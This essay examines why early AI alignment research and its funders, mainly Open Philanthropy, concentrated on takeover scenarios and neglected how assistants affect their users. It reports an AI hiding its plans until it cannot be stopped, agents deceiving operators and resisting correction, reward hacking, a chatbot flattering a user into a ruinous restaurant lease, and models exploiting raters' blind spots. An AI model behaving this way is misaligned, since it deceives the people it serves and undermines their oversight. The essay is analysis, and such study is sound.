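# Why alignment research was slow to study how AI assistants affect their users

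## What counted as alignment research in the field's first years

AI alignment is research on how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. A small number of philosophers, mathematicians and machine-learning researchers turned it into a field in the mid-2010s, mostly because they expected AI to become far more capable than people and feared that people would lose control of it. In their research agendas, they wrote at length about AI systems that seize power, and much less about how an AI assistant affects its user, including whether it flatters them, makes them dependent, or wears down their judgement.

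Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagines an AI whose final goal is to please its sponsor. It finds that it could best achieve this by turning the sponsor into a "grinning idiot". If it is still too weak to get away with that, it hides the idea and waits until nobody can stop it. A chatbot that a company has trained on users' ratings may also learn to please people. Suppose that praise has earned it higher ratings than criticism, and a user describes a plan to put all their savings into a restaurant. The chatbot calls the plan bold and well thought out, and the user signs the lease and loses the money. In this case, the company could have switched the chatbot off at any moment, and humanity is as much in charge as it was before.

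Bostrom's case is a takeover scenario, a story in which AI systems gain power over humanity against its wishes. The restaurant case raises product-adjacent questions, which are research questions about how a deployed AI product behaves towards its users and affects them. Besides money, the restaurant's owner also lost user autonomy, the ability to form beliefs, values and plans by one's own judgement. (Engineers also use "autonomy" for a machine's ability to act alone.) A field's core research is the work that its agendas, main funders and best-known teams treat as its central task. Takeover scenarios shaped the core research of alignment from the start, but product-adjacent questions mostly did not, although the founding texts describe many people whom an AI pleases, deceives or manipulates.

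### Who the people are in the founding agendas

Bostrom's book considers people either as an AI's sponsor or as humanity as a whole. Its chapter on how things go wrong concentrates on what Bostrom calls malignant failures. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of that chapter for an online reading group, describes these as failures that involve human extinction and leave no second try. One example is an AI that is told to make people smile and does so by manipulating their facial muscles or brain chemistry. A flattering chatbot falls outside this category because people survive it and can correct it.

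In the same year, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the mathematical side of the problem, published a technical agenda titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014). It sets out three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals its makers give it, specifying beneficial goals formally, and getting the agent to cooperate with its programmers while they correct their mistakes. Six research topics follow from these. Four concern the agent's reasoning: how it should model a world that contains it, choose between actions, and handle uncertainty about logical facts, and how it could trust a successor more intelligent than itself. The other two are corrigibility, meaning that the agent does not resist correction or shutdown, and value learning, meaning that it learns its goals from data about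 people.

This agenda discusses people as operators and programmers. Soares and Fallenstein bring up manipulation on the first page, where they argue that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligent agent would by default have an incentive to deceive its operators and resist debugging. Their concern is that the operators could no longer fix the machine. None of the six topics covers how manipulation affects the operators' own minds.

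Value learning comes closer to the question of how assistants affect users. Soares and Fallenstein warn that an agent which learns from examples of happy people might conclude that it should build animatronic figures that mimic happiness, and they propose that it should spot such ambiguities and ask its operators. They also recognise that operators might want an agent to do what they would want "if they were better people", but they leave most of that question to philosophy. In *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021) later wrote that AI safety researchers generally model human preferences from observed behaviour, and so avoid judging which values are at stake in a particular setting. Flattery is difficult for that approach because the observed behaviour (the user comes back, thanks the chatbot, gives it a high rating) is part of what has gone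 wrong.

A much broader list came out of a 2015 conference on the future of AI. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016; first published in *AI Magazine* in 2015) gave examples of the research called for in an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president was Tegmark. More than 8,000 people signed the letter. More than half of the list covers the short term: job losses and inequality, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons, privacy, professional ethics, and four kinds of engineering research. These are verification (proving that a system meets its specification), validity (checking that the specification was the right one), security and control. The long-term part repeats these four headings for systems that surpass people at most cognitive tasks.

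Russell and colleagues gave considerable attention to the present, so it is not quite right that the field's founders ignored it in favour of the far future. But they left out the user, and discussed people instead as workers, consumers, and owners of private data. Isolation and self-doubt are mentioned as effects of unemployment. Manipulation is listed under security, where it means unauthorised people tampering with the AI system. No item covers a commercial product that influences the beliefs of its own customers. The article does warn that its examples are not exhaustive, which limits what one can infer from any single omission.

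Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote for mainstream machine-learning researchers. The six authors came from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, and they wanted to discuss safety without invoking superintelligence. Their subject was accidents, in which a designer has some goal in mind and the finished system produces harmful results that the designer did not expect. They described five problems and illustrated them with a robot that cleans offices:

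- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: the robot gets its reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes.
- Scalable oversight: people cannot check every decision, so the robot has to learn from rare or rough feedback.
- Safe exploration: the robot should experiment with mopping, but never with a wet mop and an electrical socket.
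- Distributional shift: cleaning habits that suit a factory floor do damage in an office.

The concepts needed to think about flattery were in print in 2016, in the discussion of scalable oversight in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Ideally, Amodei and colleagues write, the robot would maximise how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody can spend hours on every training example, so designers use signals that are easier to collect, such as whether the user seems happy on seeing the office. The restaurant case has the same problem, with a business plan in place of the office. The chatbot's reward depends on the user's pleasure in the moment, but a careful verdict is possible only months later, when the accounts are in.

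"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave two reasons, in passing, to focus on something other than how assistants affect their users. Systems that only output a recommendation to a human user typically have "relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas a system that controls an industrial process can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct. And in the simple systems of the day, a flaw might be repaired without much harm. For example, if an advertising system keeps enlarging whatever is already popular, its owner can catch the fault in testing, or replace the system after a temporary loss of revenue. The paper also warned that such flaws can often go undetected inside a larger system. But the advertising fault is noticed because it loses the company money, and a chatbot that users like better because it flatters them gives the company no such warning.

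Near the end of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei and colleagues list privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as related problems that other researchers were already studying, and they call this research urgent. They set the paper's scope more by who was working on what than by what mattered, but that scope still affected what readers would look for. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matches three of the original five problems to real-world cases and examines aspects of those cases that such frameworks do not adequately address.

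### Intent alignment, and whose intent

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, later proposed a narrower definition of the subject. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano (2018) wrote that an AI A is aligned with an operator H when A "is trying to do what H wants it to do". By the time of his interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), he was calling this property intent alignment. His stereotypical bad case in that interview was an AI working at cross purposes to humanity, perhaps because it wants a lot of paperclips.

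The definition concerns motives and leaves out competence. If A buys apples for H because it believes H likes them, but H prefers oranges, A has made a mistake but is still aligned, because it was trying to do what H wanted. Christiano knew that the definition left out a lot, including the moral and psychological errors an aligned AI can make, which have to be fixed separately. He preferred it because broader definitions include subproblems that he thought were much less urgent and likely to need quite different techniques. This is a reasonable way to isolate a tractable problem, and he wrote that he had no strong view about whether "alignment" should refer to it.

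Christiano's definition covers some questions about products. If the would-be restaurateur wanted honest advice and the chatbot was trying to get a good rating, it was misaligned, because it was not trying to do what the user wanted. But this depends on the user being H. A company trains a commercial chatbot, sets its instructions and can shut it down, so H could instead be the company. Suppose the company wants long conversations, and the assistant keeps a lonely user talking until three in the morning. If H is the company, the assistant is aligned. If H is the user, the answer depends on what the user wants, and the user might answer that differently the next morning.

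Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) built their account of alignment around this gap in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length study mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind and Google Research. They count an assistant as aligned only if it responds appropriately to the competing claims of users, developers and society. Alignment then involves several parties with conflicting interests, rather than one machine and one operator, and someone has to decide which claims take priority. Gabriel and colleagues think that fair deliberation across society should settle the principles for doing so. This is a much larger undertaking than the one Christiano had marked out, and a researcher worried about takeover would understandably want to keep the two separate.

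Another difficulty remains even when the operator and the user are the same person. If the assistant's behaviour this month influences what the user will want next month, "trying to do what H wants" no longer specifies a single goal. The assistant could faithfully serve what the user wants today, or it could nudge the user towards wants that are easy to satisfy and then satisfy those, and next month the user would report being content.

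A defender of intent alignment can reasonably reply that most people do not want an assistant to manipulate them, so an assistant that really tries to do what they want will refrain. Christiano's definition also required an aligned AI to handle its uncertainty about H's preferences in the way H would like, for instance by judging when a question is worth the interruption. The reply works for users who have a view about how they want to be influenced. It is weaker for a user who enjoys praise, asks for more, and gradually stops consulting anyone else, because the assistant never goes against that user's wishes. Christiano conceded that the phrase "what H wants" was even more problematic than the word "trying", and he counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem. Alignment research therefore had room for questions about user autonomy, but they depended on a phrase that researchers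 left to clarify later.

### People as judges of AI

One early paper, *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), did put human psychology at the centre. If people teach an AI their values by answering questions, Irving and Askell wrote, the result will be only as good as the answers, and people have biases, limited knowledge and limited time. They argued that machine-learning researchers lack the training to study this, so the field should bring in psychologists and other social scientists.

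Irving and Askell's main example was debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a human judge picks the winner. The hope is that the most convincing argument will be the true and useful one. They suspected that debate would correct errors if the judge's ability was above some threshold, but amplify them if it was below, because the debaters would learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses. AI systems in 2019 could not hold such debates in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed using people as the debaters as well as the judge.

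Early trials of debate were informal. In one, two debaters argued over whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could see only one pixel from each of them. The honest debater usually won. In another, on a question from theoretical computer science, a lay judge misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater had no way of noticing the misunderstanding, so for the next attempt the organisers let a judge ask questions throughout.

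"AI Safety Needs Social Scientists" bears on flattery and persuasion. One of its examples is a personal assistant that recommends a holiday, with one side arguing for Alaska and the other for Bali. It also described news feeds that learn from clicks and likes, rather than from people's considered preferences, as already misaligned. But its seven research questions are about how good people are at judging, whether the skill carries over between subjects, and how to select, train or combine judges. When an AI misleads the judge, the harm in this framework is a corrupted training signal. A study of the holiday assistant as a product would instead have followed up with the traveller to find out whether they liked the trip and whether, a year later, they could still plan one without help. The paper was still a serious opening for social science. In OpenAI's announcement of it, Irving and Askell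 wrote that the company was starting the research and hiring full-time social scientists.

### How researchers chose problems

Soares and Fallenstein are unusually clear about why their agenda left topics out. They restricted it to topics that were tractable, uncrowded and focused on alignment in particular. They called program verification absolutely crucial but excluded it, mainly because a lively research community was already working on it.

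This is close to the reasoning that effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good with limited money and time, applies to the choice of causes. Its three usual criteria are importance (how much good it would do to solve the problem), tractability (how far extra effort would get) and neglectedness (how little work the problem already gets). Open Philanthropy, which became the field's largest funder, used them as well. One can write them as factors of a single quantity:

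good done per extra dollar = (good done per 1% of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per 1% more resources) × (% more resources per extra dollar)

The last factor is neglectedness, and it can outweigh the others. An extra $100,000 adds 10% to the resources of a field that has $1 million a year, but only 0.01% to those of a field that has $1 billion.

Someone who applied this in 2016 could easily have passed over the restaurant case. Human extinction outweighs any number of failed restaurants, and companies presumably had both the money and the motive to stop their products from giving bad advice. The assumption about companies was the weak point, because judging how neglected a problem is involves predicting what other people will do if one doesn't work on it. If companies had no motive to remove a kind of flattery that their users enjoyed, the problem was more neglected than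 it looked.

### What would count as evidence

Five agendas and one exception show what a few influential people chose to write down. Before calling a topic marginal, one would want to know its share of the field's agendas, grant money, published papers, forum posts and staff. Each measure has its own bias. Agendas record intentions. Papers lag behind interest by a year or more, while forum posts take little effort to write and may overstate it. Staff numbers would probably be the best guide to priorities, but companies seldom break them down by topic. In a fast-growing field, a topic can also gain researchers every year while its share of the total falls.

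If the share of product-adjacent questions was small, at least six explanations are available:

- Higher stakes elsewhere: a takeover could cost humanity everything, and flattery could not.
- Companies would fix it anyway: bad products lose customers, so outside research would add little.
- Nothing to study yet: widely used AI assistants did not exist.
- Difficulty of measurement: clicks and ratings are easy to count, and users' real interests are not.
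- Division of labour: researchers in AI ethics and human-computer interaction already had the subject.
- Commercial incentives and data: companies profit from engagement, and they hold the conversation records that outsiders would need.

The explanations are compatible, but they imply different histories. If a lack of products held research back, work should have picked up soon after capable assistants arrived. This fits the dates given by Gabriel and colleagues, who place the first such assistants in the second half of 2023 and presented their own April 2024 study as the first systematic treatment of the ethics of these assistants. The same explanation also implies that alignment researchers should have taken an early interest in news feeds and video recommendations, which had enormous audiences well before 2016. If measurement was the obstacle, researchers should have started with what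 is easy to test, such as whether a chatbot abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and only later studied whether people's lives go better or worse.

One explanation is that companies could be relied on to fix the problem, in which case flattery should have declined without outside pressure. Another is that the stakes seemed too low, in which case alignment researchers should have stayed away, even once they had products and data to study, until somebody connected the user's situation to catastrophe. Among the founding texts, what Amodei and colleagues wrote about recommendations and advertising directly supports both explanations. The texts give no direct support to the commercial explanation, but researchers employed by a company would be unlikely to state a commercial reason in a research agenda.

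The division of labour worked only if another field was studying how assistants affect their users. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (Andrus, Dean and colleagues, 2021) compared AI safety with research on fairness in machine learning and with research on machines that operate among people, such as self-driving cars. It found that the three fields had little contact and that each was organised around a different danger: extinction for AI safety, inequity for fairness research, and physical accidents for the third. A chatbot talking someone into opening a restaurant does not fit well under any of these. Researchers in human-computer interaction may have studied such effects. If they did not, the subject could have been neglected because each field reasonably assumed it belonged to another.

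## How the largest funder chose which AI risks to pay for

Funders, like research fields, can leave a subject to others. In 2016, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) explained which AI risks it would prioritize and why. It studies causes and recommends grants for donors to make. Its main donor is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy's criteria affected which questions safety researchers could expect to get funding for.

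### The case for AI risk in 2016

In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He thought there was at least a 10% chance of such AI within 20 years. He held that figure with moderate confidence, and was highly confident only that the chance was at least 1%.

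He judged a cause's importance by how many people it affected, how deeply it affected them, and what its most extreme outcome would be, even if that outcome was unlikely. This favours a risk that might kill everybody over one that will certainly do moderate harm to many people.

In a second post, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky argued that the funder should bet more senior staff time on the cause that year than on any of its other areas. He did not think the risks applied to AI systems at the time. He was interested in some developments short of transformative AI, such as self-driving cars and better surveillance, but thought most of the cause's importance came from transformative AI.

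Karnofsky then sorted the risks into three groups. The first was misuse, in which a government, a terrorist group or someone else seeking power would use AI to do enormous damage. The second was accidents, in which a capable system would pursue a badly specified goal and nobody could stop it. The third covered changes that come from the widespread use of AI, without any particular accident or misuse. Karnofsky was "tentatively less likely to focus on" the third group because he expected its risks to do less extreme damage, to be somewhat less neglected, and to develop gradually, with chances to respond along the way. He added that "this could easily change".

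Karnofsky's examples of risks from widespread use were all economic: automation, inequality and worse jobs. An earlier Open Philanthropy review with the same title, *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, had also put job losses among the concerns its staff had "not examined closely". Neither text discusses people coming to depend on an AI product. Karnofsky would presumably have put that risk in the leftover category, since it is hard to see where else it would have gone.

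Karnofsky worried, with some reason, that he was in an "echo chamber". The three technical advisers he had talked to most about when transformative AI might arrive were close friends whom he had met through effective altruism and GiveWell, the charity evaluator he had co-founded. Two of them, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, were lead authors of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and Karnofsky added a link to that paper when it came out in June. So the funder's priorities and the field's best-known agenda are not independent evidence of what mattered. As a check, his team approached 35 AI and machine-learning researchers whom they did not already know well, looking particularly for sceptics, and spoke to 25. Most were broadly supportive, but most had also not thought much about the subject. The team could learn from these conversations whether the worry about accidents was technically silly, but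 they were a poor way to find out whether a psychologist would have spent the money on something else.

### Applying the three reasons to user dependence

Suppose some people who use an AI assistant gradually become unable to make important decisions without it. In 2016 this problem was hypothetical and could have affected hardly anyone. More than a billion people now use AI, so Karnofsky's reasons are worth reconsidering with such users in mind.

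A harm that develops gradually is less worrying if someone is tracking it. Governments publish monthly employment figures that can show job losses building up over years, but there is no such figure for dependence on AI assistants, which also builds up slowly in each person. The companies hold the conversation records that might be used to measure it, and the people most affected may be the least inclined to complain. Exposure to assistants has not been gradual. Their audience grew to a billion within a few years, and a company can change how its assistant behaves towards all its users with one update. The company can also reverse that update, whereas nobody could undo a takeover by an AI. On balance, this reason has weakened considerably.

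The claim about less extreme damage holds up much better. The following calculation uses mostly made-up numbers. If 1% of a billion users become seriously dependent, and ten such cases are as bad as one death, the harm to those 10 million people is equivalent to 1 million deaths. If transformative AI has a 10% chance of arriving, which is Karnofsky's minimum, and a 10% chance of then killing all 8 billion people, the expected toll from takeover is 80 million deaths, or 80 times as much. With only a million users, the ratio would have been 80,000, so a thousandfold growth in users has closed most of the gap. Anyone who also counts future generations will think the gap is far larger.

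A ratio of 80 in importance does not settle where the next dollar should go. If both problems are equally tractable, the dollar does equal good on each when takeover research has 80 times as much money as research on dependence. Above that ratio, dependence is the better buy. Equal tractability may be generous to takeover research, at least as things stood in 2016. Karnofsky wrote that tractability had been his biggest reservation, since transformative AI could be more than 100 years away and work on it "could easily be futile". Dependent users, on the other hand, are available for interview. (Researchers later attempted a real cost-benefit estimate for recommender systems, but for chatbots one still has to guess.)

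Karnofsky's argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that risks from widespread AI use were less neglected. This was plausible for automation, which economists had studied for decades, but it does not follow that anyone was studying dependence on chatbots. He applied the claim to the whole category but, as far as his post shows, had checked it only for the economic risks.

### What three grants paid for

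In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, under Stuart Russell. *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* described it as the funder's biggest grant in the field up to then. Open Philanthropy (2016) expected the centre to draw researchers into AI safety and make the subject respectable. It also thought Russell was more focused on the risks it cared about than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority.

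The centre's possible topics came fairly close to the question of how AI affects its users. They included learning what people value from text and video, the structure of human value systems, and human inconsistency, and one of Russell's collaborators was a professor of psychology. A person who enjoys praise today and wishes next month that they had heard the truth is inconsistent. But the topics concerned what a machine should learn from such a person, not how it affects them. The grant also supported the whole centre, so the total does not show how much went to any one question. The same is true of the renewal in January 2021, which Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* puts at $11,955,246 over another five years.

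The reasons for the April 2022 grants are easier to determine, because applicants had to fit a published description. Open Philanthropy's *Request for proposals for projects in AI alignment* offered up to $1 million per project for work in four areas: measuring risks, improving human feedback, interpretability (working out what happens inside a neural network), and truthful and honest AI. Applicants had to explain how a good result would help prevent certain failures of training, or otherwise make it less likely that power-seeking AI would take most of humanity's influence over the future. Staff wrote that they would examine this explanation critically.

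Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) reports a total of $14,459,002 and names 24 recipients. Fourteen of them worked on human feedback or truthful AI. Both subjects matter to the user in the restaurant case, who would have been better off with a chatbot that gave its real assessment of the business plan. So some of the money went to work that might help users, not only to work on takeover scenarios. The requirement still shaped what people could propose, because researchers could easily connect work on more honest models to catastrophe but would have had more trouble doing so for a study that followed a few hundred users for a year.

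The third grant, made in September 2024, gave Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT $30,000 over three years (Good Ventures, *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — Algorithmic Alignment Group*, 2024). The group studies how people and AI systems interact, and recommendation is one of the five contexts it works in. The grant was presumably a top-up, since $10,000 a year would not have paid anyone's salary. Hadfield-Menell was also one of the 24 recipients in 2022, and Open Philanthropy noted that the new grant followed earlier support in March 2024. Anca Dragan's laboratory at Berkeley, which works on AI agents that support people, got a similar grant of $59,400, and Open Philanthropy also mentioned a separate gift to the university. The gap between these small sums and the $14.5 million is therefore weak evidence of how much the funder cared about users. The conditions attached to the larger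 grants are more informative.

### The 2025 call for technical research

By early 2025, ChatGPT had been public for more than two years. If this funder had avoided product-related questions for lack of products, its next big programme should have included some of those questions.

In its *Request for Proposals* (2025), Open Philanthropy set aside roughly $40 million to spend over five months on technical safety research in 21 areas. Most of the areas are about provoking misbehaviour in tests, catching models that hide it, or understanding how models work internally. Its stated reasons were that AI agents nearly as capable as people might develop goals that conflict with those of their developers and users, and that current safety methods might fail on systems far more capable than people. User autonomy and dependence do not appear in the synopsis of the 21 areas.

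The area nearest to this subject concerns models that trick human raters into giving them undeserved scores. The funder did not star it as a favourite. The detailed guide, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), does not contain the word "sycophancy", although it cites a study of sycophancy by Sharma and colleagues as preliminary evidence that training can teach models to exploit people's blind spots. Eligible projects had to study settings where human raters make mistakes, as judged against some better standard. The funder preferred projects in which the model actually learned to exploit those mistakes and gave egregiously bad answers as a result.

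A project on the restaurant case could have met these conditions if raters preferred an answer that praised the business plan, experts judged that answer wrong, and the model learned to give more answers like it. The study would not have needed to include the person who signed the lease.

Some of the guide's other preferences would also have steered applicants away from flattery. For research on models that break their developers' rules, the funder wanted behaviour that developers had clearly tried to forbid, rather than cases where it is unclear how a model should behave. Flattery is often unclear in this way, because the same warm reply might be useful encouragement to one user and bad advice to another. The funder was also less interested in failures caused by incompetence, which it expected to go away as developers made their models more capable. This is close to the view that companies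 will fix bad products anyway. That view is sensible for errors in arithmetic, but a more capable model may well be better at flattering people too.

Open Philanthropy warned readers against treating the list as a ranking. The areas leaned towards subjects that its grant evaluators already knew, and it expected to fund some work outside them. The list may therefore reflect the evaluators' expertise rather than an argument about stakes. Evaluators with backgrounds in machine learning will find it easier to judge a proposal about a model's internals than one about loneliness. A funder that notices this gap can correct for it by hiring.

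Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at the funder handled AI governance and policy, cautioned in late 2024 that outsiders cannot tell from a rejection why the funder turned a project down. Very often, he said, the staff thought the work was good or important, but they were the wrong team to fund it or had other priorities that quarter. He also hoped that other funders of a similar size, with different strengths, would enter the field.

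This is a fair reply to anyone who concludes from the lack of a grant that Open Philanthropy thought user dependence trivial, but it has less force where the funder published its reasons. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, excluded work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI". Coefficient Giving acknowledged in it that a wide range of other projects might improve the outcome of AI's spread. An applicant who planned to study dependent users would have known the project was ineligible unless they could connect dependence to catastrophe. As long as there was no other funder of similar size, it made little practical difference to that applicant whether the largest one thought the subject unimportant or just thought others should fund it.

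Karnofsky's ranking shifted a little. By 2025 Open Philanthropy had added "drastic societal change" to misuse and accidents as a source of severe risk. But it was still interested in potentially catastrophic effects, so the threshold for severity stayed about the same.

### Who paid for work on present harms

Karnofsky's claim about neglectedness implies that other funders would pick up the risks he left. They did not lack money. In October 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mellon and Omidyar, launched a coalition called Humanity AI and committed $500 million over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's announcement. That is more than twelve times the budget of the 2025 technical call, although the coalition has longer to spend it.

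The first grants went mostly to subjects other than how AI assistants affect their users. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) lists nine organisations receiving $500,000 each. The AI Now Institute is to work on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government, the Center for Democracy and Technology on civil rights, and the Pulitzer Center on journalism. None of the stated purposes mentions flattery, emotional reliance or dependence. Another $3 million will pay for a programme in public libraries that is meant to give communities a voice in how AI is created and used. This programme concerns collective autonomy, which differs from individual autonomy because a town could make good decisions about AI in its schools even if half its residents let a chatbot make their personal decisions.

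The $18 million includes $10 million for an open call that the coalition planned for the summer of 2026, which may still lead to projects on individual users. But the first round fits Andrus and colleagues' finding that research on present harms was organised around inequity. Each group of funders had a coherent list of concerns, but neither list included users becoming dependent on AI assistants.

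A government funder that might pay for studies of present concerns such as fairness or privacy might also pay for alignment research, so both governments and philanthropists were possible funders of work on future risks. When Open Philanthropy decided to fund the Berkeley centre in 2016, Russell already had about $280,000 from the Pentagon's research agency. He had also applied to the National Science Foundation, the US government agency that pays for much of the country's academic computer science, for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy did not wait for the foundation's decision, because it was months away and the competition was stiff.

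### Newer money for wellbeing and judgement

The programme most directly concerned with users came from OpenAI, which makes an AI assistant. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) announced up to $2 million for independent studies. Coverager's *OpenAI opens $2 million research program focused on AI and mental health* lists the topics as how people use AI in sensitive, personal situations, and how models could better recognise and respond to emotional distress. It also reports that OpenAI thought the field lacked foundational research, especially on young people, cultural differences and early signs of distress. If OpenAI was right, the subject was more neglected than Karnofsky's category as a whole.

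More than 1,000 entries had come in by late January 2026. OpenAI set grants at between $5,000 and $100,000, so the budget would cover 20 projects at the maximum grant size. Even if only a tenth of the entries were good, there were five times as many good projects as full-sized grants. This is decent evidence that by then the field was short of money rather than researchers or ideas. It is weaker evidence about earlier years, when fewer people used chatbots and the entries might not have existed.

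A grant of $100,000 will pay for a survey or an experiment, but it will cover little of a study that follows users for several years. The money also comes from the company itself, not from the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit connected to it, so a firm with a commercial interest in the answers chooses which questions about its own product to fund. Outside researchers may accept this because they have few alternatives.

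The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to health research and "AI resilience", meaning ways to reduce the technology's risks. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reported that the foundation had not announced how fast it would spend the money. Research on how AI assistants affect users could fall under either heading. The foundation's other large programme, described in its *Committing to communities* (2026), offers $50 million to community organisations and is not a research fund.

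Coefficient Giving has begun to fund work on some effects of AI that are not catastrophic. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) summarises a call worth $10 million to $30 million on AI and human health and wellbeing, especially in poorer countries. Coefficient Giving's *Global Health and Wellbeing in an Era of Transformative AI* excludes projects that mainly concern threats such as extinction, and refers them to a separate fund. Its examples include fair access to medicines that AI discovers. A study of Kenyan students who rely on a chatbot might qualify. A study of American students would probably be too weakly connected to global poverty to qualify here, or to catastrophe to qualify under the governance call.

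Coefficient Giving took a different approach to user autonomy in its *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning, which sought ways for AI to improve human decision-making. Building a tool that helps people reason is different from studying whether existing assistants make them worse at it, but both would need similar measurements, such as how well someone judges a question with the assistant and then without it. The call closed in February 2026. Later that month, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call and expected to support fewer projects than planned.

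## Recommender systems: an early proposal to study deployed products

In 2019, alignment researchers had no capable chatbot whose effects on people they could study, but billions of people already used news feeds and video homepages. These are recommender systems, software that picks a few items out of many to show each user. In May 2019, Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon posted *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. Using the same three criteria as Open Philanthropy, the post argued that effective altruists should make improving such software one of their main causes.

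The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) gave the post that month's third prize, worth $250. In CEA's *EA Forum Prize winners for May 2019* (2019), the judge who explained the awards praised the post's coherence and frankness about uncertainty, but was not sure that fixing news feeds would ever become a major focus of the movement's research.

### Clicks, and what users would want on reflection

Vendrov and Nixon criticised Facebook, YouTube, Netflix and Twitter for optimising metrics that are easy to measure, such as clicks, time spent and daily active users. These metrics are only weakly correlated with what users care about. If someone opens YouTube to learn how to mend a tap and is still watching videos at midnight, the time spent counts as a success, even if they later wish they had gone to bed. Vendrov and Nixon wanted recommenders to aim for what users would choose if they had more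 information and more time to deliberate.

One system they suggested would let people describe long-term goals, such as getting fit, in ordinary language, and would adjust its recommendations slightly to help. Another would send users a monthly summary of how they had divided their time between topics such as politics and sport, and let them set the division they preferred. Vendrov and Nixon also counted personal assistant software as a less central kind of recommender, so their proposal extended to AI assistants.

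Vendrov and Nixon thought the strongest argument for work on recommender systems was that it would help to align artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can do. The two problems seemed to share several technical difficulties. Intelligence agencies and marketers constantly attack recommenders, so researchers could learn about robustness from one that withstood them. Recommenders also have to learn complicated human goals from limited feedback, a problem Amodei and colleagues had called scalable oversight. Vendrov and Nixon agreed with Irving and Askell that AI safety needed studies of human judgement, but thought researchers could learn just as much from deployed recommenders, which hold the largest records of real human decisions. Because these systems were already in use, researchers would quickly find out which ideas worked.

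Vendrov and Nixon also described how the work could backfire. A recommender that people found kind and trustworthy might make them too willing to hand decisions to AI in general. A company that learned how to reduce the anger in a feed would also know how to increase it.

### The estimate

Their calculation of the direct harm has three steps:

1. Facebook's users spent about 1 billion hours a day on the site, YouTube's slightly more, and Netflix's 140 million. Vendrov and Nixon used a total of 2.4 billion, a little above the sum of these figures.
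2. Dividing 2.4 billion hours by the 24 hours in a day gives 100 million. On average, then, 100 million people are using one of these services at any moment, which adds up to 100 million years of human experience per year.
3. If this time is 1% worse than it would be with an aligned recommender, the loss is 1 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) per year. One QALY is a year of life in full health.

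The first two steps are fairly solid. The 1% is a guess. Vendrov and Nixon called it conservative, but they could easily imagine the true loss being a hundred times larger or smaller.

To compare this with other causes, they used a scoring system from 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to effective altruists. The scores are on a logarithmic scale, where each extra point means roughly three times as much good.

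| Problem | Scale | Neglectedness | Solvability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommenders, direct harm | 8 | 6–8 | 6–7 | 20–23 |
| Recommenders, effect on AI risk | 15 | 6–8 | 2–3 | 23–26 |
| Climate change | | | | 20 |
| Risks from AI | | | | 27 |

On these figures, making feeds better for their users was at least as good a cause as climate change, and the effect on AI risk was worth about 30 times as much again. The percentages behind the scores give a different picture. 80,000 Hours had put the scale of AI risk at 3 billion QALYs a year, and Vendrov and Nixon thought that solving the recommender problem might reduce this risk by 0.01% to 0.1%. That is 300,000 to 3 million QALYs a year. They also thought that about 100 more people could solve a large part of the direct problem within a few years. If "a large part" means half, this would save 500,000 QALYs a year, so the two benefits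 are of similar size. (One could object that 0.1% is too low. They had also guessed that aligned recommenders would solve 1% to 10% of the whole alignment problem.)

Vendrov noted that he had "very low confidence that these numbers mean anything". The post also gives about a 30% chance that its model of the problem is wrong in a way that dramatically undermines the analysis. The estimate still helps show which inputs matter. Whether helping users was a good enough reason on its own depended mostly on the 1% figure, which nobody had measured.

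### Would companies have done it anyway?

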